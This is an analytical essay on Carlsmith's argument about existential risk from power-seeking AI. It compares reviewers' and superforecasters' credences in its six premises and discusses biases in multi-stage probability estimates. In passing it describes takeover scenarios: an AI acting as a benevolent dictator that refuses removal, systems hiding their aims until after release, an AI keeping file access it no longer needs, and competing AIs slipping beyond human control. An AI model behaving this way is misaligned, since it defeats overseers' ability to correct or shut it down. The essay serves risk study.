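Garfinkel and Carlsmith used the word "planning" differently. Garfinkel meant a process that improves a system's general way of acting by trying out alternatives in a simulation. On that definition, he couldn't see how a network with fixed parameters that passes each input through once could plan, however large it was. Carlsmith replied that such a network could still predict the results of several actions and choose between them, which would count as planning in his sense. Yet both gave the Incentives premise 80 percent. Garfinkel denied that planners are inherently more useful than systems that learn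 everything from experience. He based his estimate mainly on planning being the most efficient approach with available techniques. Carlsmith thought some tasks probably require planning, such as building a car from unfamiliar materials on a new planet.

They also disagreed about whether a large network of separate AI models should count as one system. Garfinkel gave the example of a fully automated corporation, which might plan as a whole even if none of its parts did much planning. He suggested the definition could exclude loose networks of thousands of models. Carlsmith was unsure how much this mattered, but didn't want readers to assume that a modular system would avoid all the problems in his report.

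Garfinkel proposed defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. Carlsmith objected that this would include systems that produce plans without pursuing objectives. He also wanted to measure capability against the world of 2021, so that a system could qualify even if everyone's defenses had improved too much for it to gain power. Strong defenses might keep Timelines false under Garfinkel's definition, because no system could expect to gain that much power, whereas under Carlsmith's they would count against High-Impact Failures or Disempowerment. Switching to Garfinkel's definition would therefore lower the probability of Timelines and raise the probabilities of the later premises.

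Soares openly used a different concept, AI systems that can carry out "long and deep cognitive chains" sufficient for tasks such as designing lethal nanotechnology. He considered agentic planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith did and thought strategic awareness mattered less. He warned that these definitions might explain some of their apparent disagreement and might move more of it under Alignment Difficulty. His concept also excluded minds that are extensions of a human's will. Carlsmith didn't want that exclusion in the definition because it would no longer leave open whether the systems would be aligned once people could build them.

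Aschenbrenner gave Timelines 25 percent, partly because he took strategic awareness to involve very advanced long-range planning. Carlsmith's definition requires an accurate model of the effects of gaining power, which a system could have without being able to deceive people for ten years. If Aschenbrenner meant the more demanding ability, he should have found long-term deception more likely once he assumed Timelines was true. But he also cited the difficulty of such deception as a reason to doubt Disempowerment, which he gave 20 percent, so he may have counted some of that difficulty twice.

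### What "strong incentives" means

The reviewers' form defines incentives with an example about tables. If people will buy tables, and flammable ones are the only kind that can be made or the most efficient to make, there are incentives to make them even though customers would prefer fire-resistant ones. So there can be incentives to build APS systems even if nobody particularly wants AI that plans or understands power. But the example doesn't show how large an incentive has to be to count as strong.

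That omission was part of a 2025 online forum dispute. A critic described Carlsmith's 80 percent as the chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant called this false as stated, because strong incentives to build something are different from someone trying to build it, and APS systems are a much narrower category than agentic AI. The critic accepted the correction. The second participant thought Carlsmith's overall argument underestimated the risk, but would still have given Incentives about 90 percent.

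Someone then offered to bet against the 90 percent figure, defining strong incentives as more than $1 billion a year in spending toward the goal. They had trouble imagining any definition that the world didn't already meet. The participant who had given the figure replied that they had meant much larger incentives, and only for APS systems at the time when people could build them. Other AI designs that narrowly miss the definition might be more competitive by then. After further thought, this participant moved closer to 95 percent and thought it very likely that people would be willing to pay over $50 billion for a strong APS system right away.

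So one person could be almost certain about present demand while giving other designs a 5 or 10 percent chance of winning. Raising Incentives from 80 to 100 percent would add only about 1.3 percentage points to Carlsmith's total, even if the later credences stayed the same. The ambiguity matters more for Nanda and the two anonymous reviewers, who gave 50 percent, and for Thorstad, who gave 20. Someone who answered 50 percent because they doubted APS designs would win might answer almost 100 percent if asked about spending.

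### What makes alignment hard enough

Garfinkel wasn't sure what counted as misaligned power-seeking, since some cases might be fairly mild or harmless. He assumed a minimum level of seriousness when he gave Alignment Difficulty 15 percent. A reviewer who also counted milder cases, such as an AI system quietly keeping access to a file it no longer needed, could expect the same amount of dangerous behavior and still give a higher figure. But they would then have to give High-Impact Failures a lower probability, because more of the misaligned systems would be harmless.

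Soares measures difficulty against a deadline. He expects alignment to be too hard to solve between the first sufficiently capable system and the moment somebody deploys one, though he doesn't expect it to be harder than every other technical problem people have faced. Carlsmith's premise instead compares the difficulty of building an aligned system with that of building a misaligned one. If alignment takes one extra year and a rival will deploy in six months, Soares would consider it hard enough for disaster, while a reader comparing the work involved might not call it "much harder". Carlsmith replied that he expected years of useful experiments on systems that already posed the relevant problems.

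Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith came from the phrase "at least superficially attractive to deploy". He imagined a team releasing an obviously unsafe system because a government already had a copy and was about to use it more recklessly. He thought people under that kind of pressure would deploy a system even if it didn't look very good. Carlsmith found this example plausible, but he was less willing to believe that developers who saw an AI drawing up plans to kill everyone would simply retrain it until it stopped showing such plans.

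Lifland objected that Carlsmith's premises leave out cases in which people deploy systems that don't look attractive. Soares counts at least some of these cases toward Alignment Difficulty and leaves others, mainly unintentional deployment, outside the argument. The two pessimists could therefore agree on how often people will deploy such systems and still report different credences for Alignment Difficulty.

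### When people hand over power

Several reviewers had trouble deciding which futures count as disempowerment. Garfinkel was sure that futures in which AI systems kill everyone or rule without any human input count, but he was less sure about the world of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human brains dominate the economy. Carlsmith answered that this depends on whether the copies count as human and how intentional the transition was. He described as an edge case a future in which people give up power through a series of voluntary trades but, on reflection, would not have wanted the result.

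Garfinkel's 75 percent for Catastrophe partly reflects another borderline case. He imagined an AI system that acts like a benevolent dictator, sharing many human values but refusing to let people remove it. He wasn't sure whether this counted as disempowerment. Carlsmith was inclined to say it wasn't the relevant kind if people could still direct large amounts of resources as they wished. On that definition, the Disempowerment premise is false in such a future, so the case should not count as disempowerment that turns out well.

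Garfinkel gave 30 percent to Disempowerment and 75 percent to Catastrophe, for a joint probability of 22.5 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of his disempowerment cases were benevolent dictatorships in which people kept plenty of resources, and that he considered none of them catastrophic. Excluding these cases from Disempowerment would lower it to 24 percent and raise Catastrophe to just under 94 percent, leaving the joint probability at 22.5 percent.

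Levinstein wanted more attention to people giving AI systems power voluntarily. Tarsney thought it plausible that in some of these futures people should have empowered the systems but had failed to. Aschenbrenner expected that people who let an AI take over would mostly do so because its goals were only slightly wrong. His example was a system that maximizes GDP and neglects opera. He compared the likely result to a disfavored political party taking power, and wrote that this objection was probably mostly about the framing of "disempowerment".

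Carlsmith also disagreed with Aschenbrenner about the facts. He thought that in most worlds where the first five premises are true, people would have wanted to stop losing power but couldn't. Aschenbrenner had a second reason for assigning 50 percent to Catastrophe, which was that AI systems might have better values than humans. Redefining disempowerment to exclude power that people hand over willingly might remove his first reason but not this one.

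Aschenbrenner had also assumed that the argument needed one AI system to take over the world. Carlsmith replied that his main concern didn't require this. He described a world in which many powerful systems each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They compete and keep one another in check, but people can no longer compete with any of them. Carlsmith expected much of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner to be about whether humans and the AI tools they control could stay competitive.

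Carlsmith told Garfinkel that he would like to be clearer himself about how disempowerment might happen. He put most weight on two possibilities. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive advantage and take nearly all the power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over perhaps less than five years.

Anonymous 2, an academic computer scientist, gave Catastrophe a probability well below 0.1 percent. As the form words the premise, this means humanity's long-term potential would almost certainly survive even if AI permanently disempowered nearly everyone. The nine other reviewers who answered gave between 50 and 98 percent. According to a note in Carlsmith's table, Anonymous 2 may have misinterpreted the premise, perhaps by answering how likely such a catastrophe is overall. Changing the answer to 95 percent would still leave the total below 0.5 percent,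 because the reviewer gave Disempowerment less than 1 percent. According to another note, the reviewer's Timelines entry could mean either over 99 percent or over 0.99 percent.

### Testing whether reviewers moved the same doubt

If reviewers agreed about the risk but placed their doubts in different premises, those who gave Alignment Difficulty a lower credence would give High-Impact Failures a higher one. Moving a condition from one premise to the other would raise the first credence and lower the second by the same factor. If reviewers differed only in this way, they would all have the same product for the two premises, and the logarithms of the two credences would have a correlation of −1.

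Ten reviewers gave credences for both premises as the form stated them. Excluding Thorstad, whose 0.1 percent would dominate the calculation, leaves nine. Among these nine, the correlation between the two credences is −0.15, which is in the predicted direction but close to zero. The product of the two credences ranges from 7.5 percent for Garfinkel to 67.5 percent for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The typical spread, measured by the standard deviation of the logarithms, is a factor of about 1.7 for Alignment Difficulty, 2.0 for High-Impact Failures and 2.3 for their product. The product varies more than either premise, but slightly less than the factor of 2.5 that would result if the two were uncorrelated.

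The correlation changes sign depending on which reviewers are included. Soares can also be added because his comments give six rough credences, including 90 percent for Alignment Difficulty and 95 percent for High-Impact Failures.

| Reviewers included | Number | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nine without Thorstad or Soares | 9 | −0.15 |
| The nine plus Soares | 10 | −0.05 |
| The nine plus Thorstad | 10 | +0.24 |
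| The nine without Anonymous 1 | 8 | +0.37 |
| The nine without Anonymous 1 or Wallace | 7 | +0.59 |

Even if the nine reviewers were a random sample of experts, the usual 95 percent interval for their correlation would run from about −0.74 to +0.57, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong tendency in either direction. Garfinkel found High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment hard to judge separately, so those two premises might show the pattern more clearly. But their correlation is no more informative, at −0.11 for the nine reviewers and +0.54 without Anonymous 1.

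A correlation near zero could also result from two opposite effects cancelling out. People who are generally pessimistic about AI tend to give high credences to several premises, which raises the correlation, but people who place the same doubt in different premises lower it. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment, which are not adjacent, have a correlation of +0.61 among the nine reviewers. This is consistent with a general outlook influencing both credences, but nine people are too few to establish that.

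Garfinkel gives the two premises 15 and 50 percent, while Anonymous 1, a software engineer at an AI research team, gives them 80 and 10, so their products are 7.5 and 8 percent. The two reviewers could be counting the same doubt under different premises, but nine reviewers form 36 pairs, and some pairs will have similar products by chance. They also give different reasons. Garfinkel doubts that training would produce dangerous power-seeking, whereas Anonymous 1 expects warning shots and feedback to prevent disasters.

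Wallace suspects that researchers will need to understand AI goals to build APS systems at all, and Anonymous 1 similarly thinks that increasing AI capabilities might require better control over how the systems make decisions. Both views should lower the probability of Alignment Difficulty, but Wallace gives it 30 percent and Anonymous 1 gives it 80. Anonymous 1 may have counted the point under another premise or given it little weight. Counting it elsewhere can't explain all of the difference, since Wallace gives the two premises a joint probability of 28.5 percent and Anonymous 1 gives them only 8. Both still state a total of about 2 percent because Wallace gives Timelines 10 percent and Anonymous 1 gives it 90.

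### Totals that differ from the premises

On the form, ten reviewers gave exact figures for at least five premises. For nine of them, the product of these figures is within a percentage point of the total probability they stated. This is weak evidence that their answers were consistent, because some got their total by multiplying the figures. Garfinkel, for example, wrote that his answers imply 0.4 percent.

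Kokotajlo is the exception. His six credences multiply to about 44 percent, but his stated total is 65 percent. If he was answering the form's question, which was the probability of catastrophe in scenarios where all six premises are true, his numbers are inconsistent. But Carlsmith labeled that column of his table a rough overall probability of doom, not necessarily calculated from the premises. If Kokotajlo was answering that broader question, about a third of the risk he saw came from scenarios outside the argument. Lifland gave separate estimates of 30 percent for the six premises and 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe involving AI.

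The summary of Kokotajlo's objections also mentions the multiple stage fallacy, so he may have thought his answers to the separate premises were too low. His answers to the five premises other than Timelines averaged about 89 percent. With Timelines kept at 77 percent, they would have had to average about 97 percent for the product of all six to reach 65 percent.

Soares provides a clearer comparison because he answered both versions of the argument. He gave the three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to 77 percent. For the six-premise version, he quickly chose 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. Since he gave Incentives 100 percent, both versions cover the same catastrophes on his view, and his results should have matched. He took the difference as a sign that he had not fully corrected for the multiple stage fallacy, and thought his real probability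 was higher than either result.

However, he had rounded each answer to the nearest 5 percent. Raising Alignment Difficulty from 90 to 95 percent and either High-Impact Failures or Disempowerment from 95 to 100 percent would close the gap.

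## What superforecasters answered to the same questions

Most of the twelve reviewers already worked on AI or philosophy. Open Philanthropy also paid Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, $231,000 for a review by people with a record of accurate prediction. The company grew out of the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Each year the project picked the top 2 percent of its volunteers, called them superforecasters and put them in teams, according to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* by Kokotajlo (2019), who is also one of the twelve reviewers. The company treats the word as a trademark. In Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, superforecasting means a team-based process that aggregates many judgments, and being good at forecasting isn't enough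 to qualify.

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters independently filled in a survey very similar to the reviewers' form. Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where forecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters added forecasts. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for a last round. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts. Carlsmith (2023) published them beside his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

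| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of the 21, working alone | Final median, May 2023 | Carlsmith's running product | Running product of final medians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
| High-Impact Failures | 65% | 30% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
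| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% | – | – |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and much lower ones to the last three. Their medians make it twice as likely as his credences do that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find aligned ones much harder to make. Including the fourth premise, High-Impact Failures, brings the joint probabilities close together, at 14 percent for Carlsmith and 10 percent for the superforecasters. They disagree most about whether a trillion dollars of damage would be followed by permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith puts the probability at 40 percent, and the superforecasters' final median is 5 percent.

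Moving the line between Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures could explain some of the difference on those two premises. If Carlsmith used a broader definition that raised his credence in Alignment Difficulty to 58 percent, his credence in High-Impact Failures would fall to about 45 percent, which is closer to the panel's 25 percent. But moving that line can't affect the probability of Disempowerment.

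The Timelines figure may be out of date. The panel gave a 40 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, which was defined differently from APS systems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, with 2047 as the median year if it does. However, raising Timelines from 80 to 100 percent would increase the product of the final medians only from 0.21 to 0.26 percent.

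### Forecasters who knew AI and forecasters who did not

The spreadsheet of individual answers labels ten of the 21 superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. The medians below use only exact figures, so they exclude a few answers such as "less than 1%" and one non-expert's blank for Alignment Difficulty.

| Premise | AI experts | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
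| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| Stated total | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The experts gave Alignment Difficulty a much higher credence and High-Impact Failures a much lower one than the non-experts did. The product of each person's two credences has a median of about 9 percent among the experts and 11 percent among the non-experts. This pattern could arise if the two groups agreed about the risk but drew the line between the premises differently. For example, the experts might count a dangerous system that testers catch before release as a failure of alignment, and the non-experts might not. But the experts might also simply think that alignment is hard and that developers are careful.

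The test applied to the reviewers is a little more informative here, because twenty superforecasters gave credences for both premises. Two of them put High-Impact Failures below 0.1 percent and would dominate a correlation of logarithms, so it is safer to correlate ranks. The rank correlation is −0.30, and a negative correlation is what moving the line would produce. It is still negative, at −0.20, without AI Expert 8, who gave the premises 100 and 0.001 percent, and it is −0.51 without Non-expert 6, who gave both 100 percent. But a rough 95 percent interval runs from −0.66 to +0.16, so there may be no real negative relationship between the superforecasters' two answers.

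The forecasters were sharply divided on Catastrophe. Of the twenty who gave an exact figure, nine chose 95 percent or more, seven chose 20 percent or less, and only four were in between. With answers this far apart, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way, which may be why it fell from 76.5 to 40 percent between the rounds. The addition of new forecasters could have had the same effect even if nobody changed their mind.

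### A total of 1 percent or 0.2 percent

The final medians multiply to about 0.2 percent, but the panel's median stated total is 1 percent. The two can differ even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose Ann gives two premises 20 and 80 percent, Ben gives them 80 and 20, and Cara gives both 20. The median for each premise is 20 percent, and these medians multiply to 4 percent. But the three forecasters' totals are 16, 16 and 4 percent, so the median total is 16 percent. If Cara gave both premises 80 percent, the medians would multiply to 64 percent, while the median total would still be 16 percent.

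With six premises, this effect could easily account for the whole fivefold gap, but the individual answers from 2022 suggest that it runs in the opposite direction. For the eighteen forecasters who gave an exact total, multiplying the medians of the six premises gives 1.3 percent. The median of their individual products is only 0.20 percent, and the median of their stated totals is 0.25 percent. Taking medians first therefore made the result nearly seven times too high, and it also made the result too high for the twelve reviewers.

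This effect could explain the final gap only if it had reversed between the two rounds. That is possible, since the group changed and some people may not have answered every question. But from the first round to the last, the product of the panel's medians fell from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, while the median stated total rose from 0.3 to 1 percent. It seems more likely that at least some forecasters in the final round gave totals higher than the product of their own probabilities for the premises.

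### Did multiplying lower the totals?

The superforecasters' survey had one question that the earlier reviewers' form lacked. It asked whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different result from estimating the total directly and, if so, in which direction. The survey introduced the question by describing the worry about the multiple stage fallacy and two ways it might arise: people might not fully suppose that the earlier premises are true, or they might avoid extreme probabilities.

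The forecasters' numbers give a partial answer. For thirteen of the eighteen with exact totals, the stated total matches the product of the six credences, apart from rounding and other small differences. These matches say little about bias, because many of the thirteen probably multiplied. AI Expert 1's total of 0.000009 percent, for instance, is hardly a figure that anyone would reach by imagining the future directly. The other five are more interesting:

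| Forecaster | Product of the six credences | Stated total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| AI Expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Four of the five totals are higher than the product, as critics of long lists of premises would predict. But in two of those cases, confusion about what the questions meant is at least as good an explanation. AI Expert 9 gave Catastrophe 10 percent, assuming the other five premises are true. The probability that all six are true can't be higher than that, yet this forecaster's total is 15 percent. AI Expert 4 gave Catastrophe 6 percent and a total of 5 percent. Those answers are consistent only if the first five premises are jointly about 83 percent likely, but this forecaster gave Disempowerment alone 5 percent. Both forecasters may have had a wider class of catastrophes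 in mind for one of their answers, or may have forgotten to assume that humanity was already disempowered. The spreadsheet also lists Non-expert 10's total as "20% or around 0%", next to a credence of 20 percent in Catastrophe.

The forecasters showed little reluctance to use extreme probabilities. Of the twenty who gave a figure for Alignment Difficulty, eleven gave at least one credence of 1 percent or less, or of 99 percent or more. Seven of those eleven gave a credence of 99 percent or more, where the critics expect people to hold back. Avoiding extremes therefore doesn't seem to be a general explanation for the forecasters' low totals. The other mechanism, failing to suppose that the earlier premises are true, could still have lowered many of the totals. Forecasters who made that mistake and then multiplied their credences would still look consistent.

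### One forecaster, two definitions of strategic awareness

AI Expert 10 answered every question twice, once for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". This is the closest thing in the study to an experiment on definitions, since the same person judged the same argument with one term defined differently.

Carlsmith averaged the two sets because having both in the spreadsheet distorted the medians. An average doesn't show how far the two answers were apart, but it limits the distance. Since no probability can be above 100 percent, an average of 91.5 means that neither answer was below 83. If he used simple averages, the limits are:

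| Premise | Average | Lowest and highest possible answers | Largest possible gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines | 91.5% | 83% and 100% | 17 points |
| Incentives | 89% | 78% and 100% | 22 points |
| Alignment Difficulty | 49% | 0% and 98% | 98 points |
| High-Impact Failures | 0.054% | 0% and 0.108% | 0.1 points |
| Disempowerment | 29% | 0% and 58% | 58 points |
| Catastrophe | 78% | 56% and 100% | 44 points |

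Aschenbrenner's demanding reading of "APS systems" may have lowered his credence in Timelines a great deal, but this forecaster gave the premise at least 83 percent on both readings, so the definition can't have made much difference to whether they expected such systems by 2070. Their probability for Alignment Difficulty could have changed far more. An effect there would make sense, because a system that understands power better is also better at hiding its aims until after release.

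This forecaster's overall total could not have differed much between the two definitions. It averages 0.1 percent, so even if one definition gave zero, the other gave no more than about 0.3 percent, allowing for rounding. High-Impact Failures was at most about 0.1 percent under both definitions, which is low enough that changing the meaning of strategic awareness could not have brought the total near Carlsmith's 5 percent. The case is less informative about people who give moderate answers to the later premises. If their later credences stayed the same, a shift in Alignment Difficulty would carry through to their total.

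The choice of which set went into the spreadsheet could also affect the panel's median on Catastrophe, because of the gap between the camps. Depending on the original answers, that median could have been anywhere from 65.5 to 85 percent. The medians for the other five premises could have moved by no more than three points.

### Why Carlsmith changed his estimate only a little

Carlsmith says the results moved him only somewhat toward the superforecasters. The written arguments he had engaged with hadn't persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to defer to numbers without persuasive arguments behind them, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he does.

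He admits that the last reason has limits. If higher numbers from the panel would have made him more worried, lower ones have to make him at least a little less worried. Suppose he started at 5 percent, thought there was an 80 percent chance that the panel's numbers would be lower than his, and would have gone up to 9 percent if they had been higher. To be consistent, he would have to go down to 4 percent on seeing lower numbers, since 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The more he expected lower numbers, the less they should change his estimate. He hadn't written down a forecast beforehand, but thinks he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

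He also acknowledges a weakness in his point about unpersuasive arguments. Much of the disagreement may be about how much weight each consideration deserves, and good forecasters may have their greatest advantage in judging this. This skill is hard to convey in a written review. If so, finding nothing new in the reviews is only weak evidence that the numbers are wrong.

Other studies have found a similar gap. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group of eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 percent, while a group of eleven people concerned about AI put it at 20 percent. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed, so those figures don't show what a typical superforecaster believes. Carlsmith also cites the institute's earlier Existential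 Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters gave lower numbers than domain experts even after discussion, though one participant has said that their subgroup hardly argued at all.

Carlsmith is least willing to defer on Catastrophe, where the final median is 40 percent and his own estimate is 95. He considers it substantially a philosophical and ethical question whether permanent disempowerment by AI would be an existential catastrophe, and a good record of predicting elections or wars doesn't show good judgment on such questions. The answer also depends on predictions about what the AI systems would do with their power and how people would live under them, but two forecasters who expected the same future could still give 5 and 99 percent because they value different things.

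Replacing the panel's 40 percent for Catastrophe with Carlsmith's 95 percent raises the product of the final medians only from 0.2 to 0.5 percent, still about a tenth of his total. Most of the remaining difference comes from Disempowerment, which is much more a question about what will happen than Catastrophe is. Using Carlsmith's 40 percent for that premise as well would raise the product to about 4 percent. On a separate question, the panel gave a 6 percent chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control of it would cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential by 2200.

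## Experiments on splitting, merging and rewording uncertain events

Four superforecasters gave total probabilities higher than the product of their credences in the individual premises, as critics of long lists of premises would predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this criticism the multiple stage fallacy in 2016.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 percent chance at each, for an overall chance of about 2 percent. Trump was well ahead in the primaries when Yudkowsky wrote his post, and went on to win the nomination.

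In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes three problems that Yudkowsky saw in multi-stage estimates. The first is that people don't fully condition each stage on the earlier ones having happened. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by picturing Trump as he seemed in 2015, rather than after he had beaten his rivals several times. If the chances had started at 50 percent and risen to 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 percent as Trump kept winning, the overall probability would have been 14 percent. The second is that people overlook routes to the outcome that skip a stage. The third is that people tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can push the overall probability of almost anything toward zero. Yudkowsky added that skeptics are tempted to list more stages.

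Trump's win doesn't show that 2 percent was wrong, since about one in fifty events with that probability will happen. The complaint about conditioning would be the same if he had lost.

Yudkowsky's other example was Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had also considered physical revival, which would skip the step of scanning the brain, and given it less than 0.1 percent. He conceded that it is hard to reason as if several surprising things had already happened. An early version of his model also had so many "other" categories that they alone gave cryonics a 75 percent chance of failing. But he denied being a motivated skeptic, saying he had wanted cryonics to work and had decided in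 advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman also defended the method in general. Businesses often estimate how many visitors to a website will become customers by multiplying the rates at which people pass each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate. But a business can correct its estimates by counting how many people pass each step, which isn't possible for the six premises because there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

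Carlsmith gives the multi-step form of his argument as one reason for caution about his numbers, and he wrote the appendix with fewer premises partly in response. He kept the six premises in the main text because he cared more about productive debate than about any particular number. Even if the premises are merged, a catastrophe of the kind he describes still requires people to build the systems, lose control of them and fail to regain it. Someone who answers a single question about the total probability can easily forget one of these steps.

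### Supposing that earlier premises are true

In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Ward Edwards describes a test of how people revise probabilities. One bag contains 70 percent red chips and 30 percent blue, and another has the opposite mix. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people then give the mostly red bag a probability of 70 to 80 percent, but the right answer is 97 percent. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four extra red chips make the odds about 30 to 1.

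On a log-odds scale, an answer of 75 percent is only about a third of the way from even odds to the correct odds. Suppose a reader would give Disempowerment 20 percent before assuming the first four premises, and should give it 40 percent after. If they moved only a third of the way, they would give it about 26 percent. With Carlsmith's other credences unchanged, the overall probability would drop from 5.1 to 3.3 percent.

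That supports Yudkowsky's first complaint, but a bag of chips is a much simpler problem than the future of AI. The people in the experiment knew exactly how informative each chip was. They had also seen the evidence, while a reader of Carlsmith's premises only imagines it, and Yudkowsky thought people would adjust even less to imagined evidence. Adjusting too little makes the product too low only if the earlier premises make the later ones more likely. If they make the later ones less likely, the product will be too high.

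### Listing the ways something can fail

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how people respond to lists that leave things out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, to show why a car might not start. Some people saw the full tree, while others saw a pruned version without several main branches, such as the starting and ignition systems. Both trees had a branch for all other problems, so people with the pruned tree should have counted the missing causes there.

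People assigned an average of 44 percent to causes other than the battery, the fuel system and the engine when the tree named them separately, but only 22 percent when it combined them. Experienced car mechanics also gave the combined causes too little probability, though they surely knew that cars have ignition systems. People also considered a branch more important when the tree presented it as two.

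Tversky and Koehler explained such results in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people judge how strongly the evidence supports each description of an event, and a description that names specific possibilities brings more evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for its alternative, the probability that a person gives to A is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

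Replacing a general description of an event with a list of the cases it covers, which Tversky and Koehler call unpacking, can raise the probability people assign to the same event. In one of their experiments, students estimated the probability that a person who had died in the past year had died of a given cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58 percent, but the estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 percent. The average for "unnatural causes" was 32 percent, while the estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53 percent.

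Unpacking an event raises its probability when the list contains different ways for it to happen. Carlsmith's six premises must all be true for a catastrophe to happen, so they are closer to a list of six ways to avoid one. For example, APS systems might not become feasible, or people might have little reason to build them. Support theory therefore predicts that splitting the argument into six premises will lower the probability people assign to a catastrophe. But unpacking a single premise could raise that premise's probability. A reader who has just gone through a list of ways that AI systems could escape control might give Disempowerment a higher credence than one who hasn't.

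In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) suggested another explanation, that people start by giving every option on a list the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. If so, the probabilities they give depend on how many options the list has. The bias appeared in all five of their studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis were susceptible.

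The probability of catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument could start at any of three numbers, depending on how the outcomes are divided. Someone who knows nothing about AI and considers only "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would start at 50 percent. If they divided "no catastrophe" according to which of the six premises fails first, there would be seven outcomes, and catastrophe would start at 14 percent. If they treated each premise as a separate yes-or-no question starting at 50 percent, the product would be 1.6 percent.

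People with relevant knowledge move away from these starting points, but perhaps not far enough. The table below shows what would happen if every answer moved a fifth of the way from the person's real belief toward 50 percent. It treats the credences of Carlsmith and two of his reviewers as their real beliefs. The one-fifth figure is invented.

| Credences | Real total | Product after the pull | Direct estimate after the pull |
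| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.3% | 14% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 26% | 45% |

Splitting the argument makes the estimate much less accurate for Kokotajlo, because he gives high credences to all six premises. A direct estimate would be almost exactly right for him, since the product of his credences, 44 percent, is already close to 50 percent. His stated total of 65 percent is higher than that product, which fits this pattern. For Carlsmith and Garfinkel, the direct estimate is much further off than the product. Garfinkel's product rises, because three of his credences are well below 50 percent and the pull toward 50 percent increases them.

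A pull of this strength would keep every answer between 10 and 90 percent, but many reviewers and superforecasters gave answers outside that range. They had also read long arguments about the premises, while people in laboratory studies usually spend a few minutes on a question. On the other hand, Fox and Clemen found the bias strongest where people knew least, and nobody has experience of an AI takeover. If the pull acted on the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, the error would be smaller but in the same direction, with Carlsmith's product at 4.7 percent and his direct estimate at 8.8 percent.

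### Events that need several things to happen

If people overestimate the probability that several things will all happen, direct estimates of a multi-step catastrophe will be too high. Bar-Hillel tested this in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) by asking people to bet on one of two events. One was drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The other was drawing red seven times in a row from a bag with 90 percent red marbles, putting the marble back each time. Most people chose the seven draws, although the probability of drawing red every time is only 48 percent (0.9⁷). They seem to have started from 90 percent and adjusted down too little.

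A person who finds each of Carlsmith's six premises fairly plausible could make the same mistake when asked directly for the probability that all six are true. Multiplying the credences in the premises prevents this, but only for steps that have their own premises. High-Impact Failures combines the release of misaligned systems with a trillion dollars of damage, so someone who judges it as a single event might overestimate its probability. The product of the six credences would then be too high, and splitting the premise would lower it.

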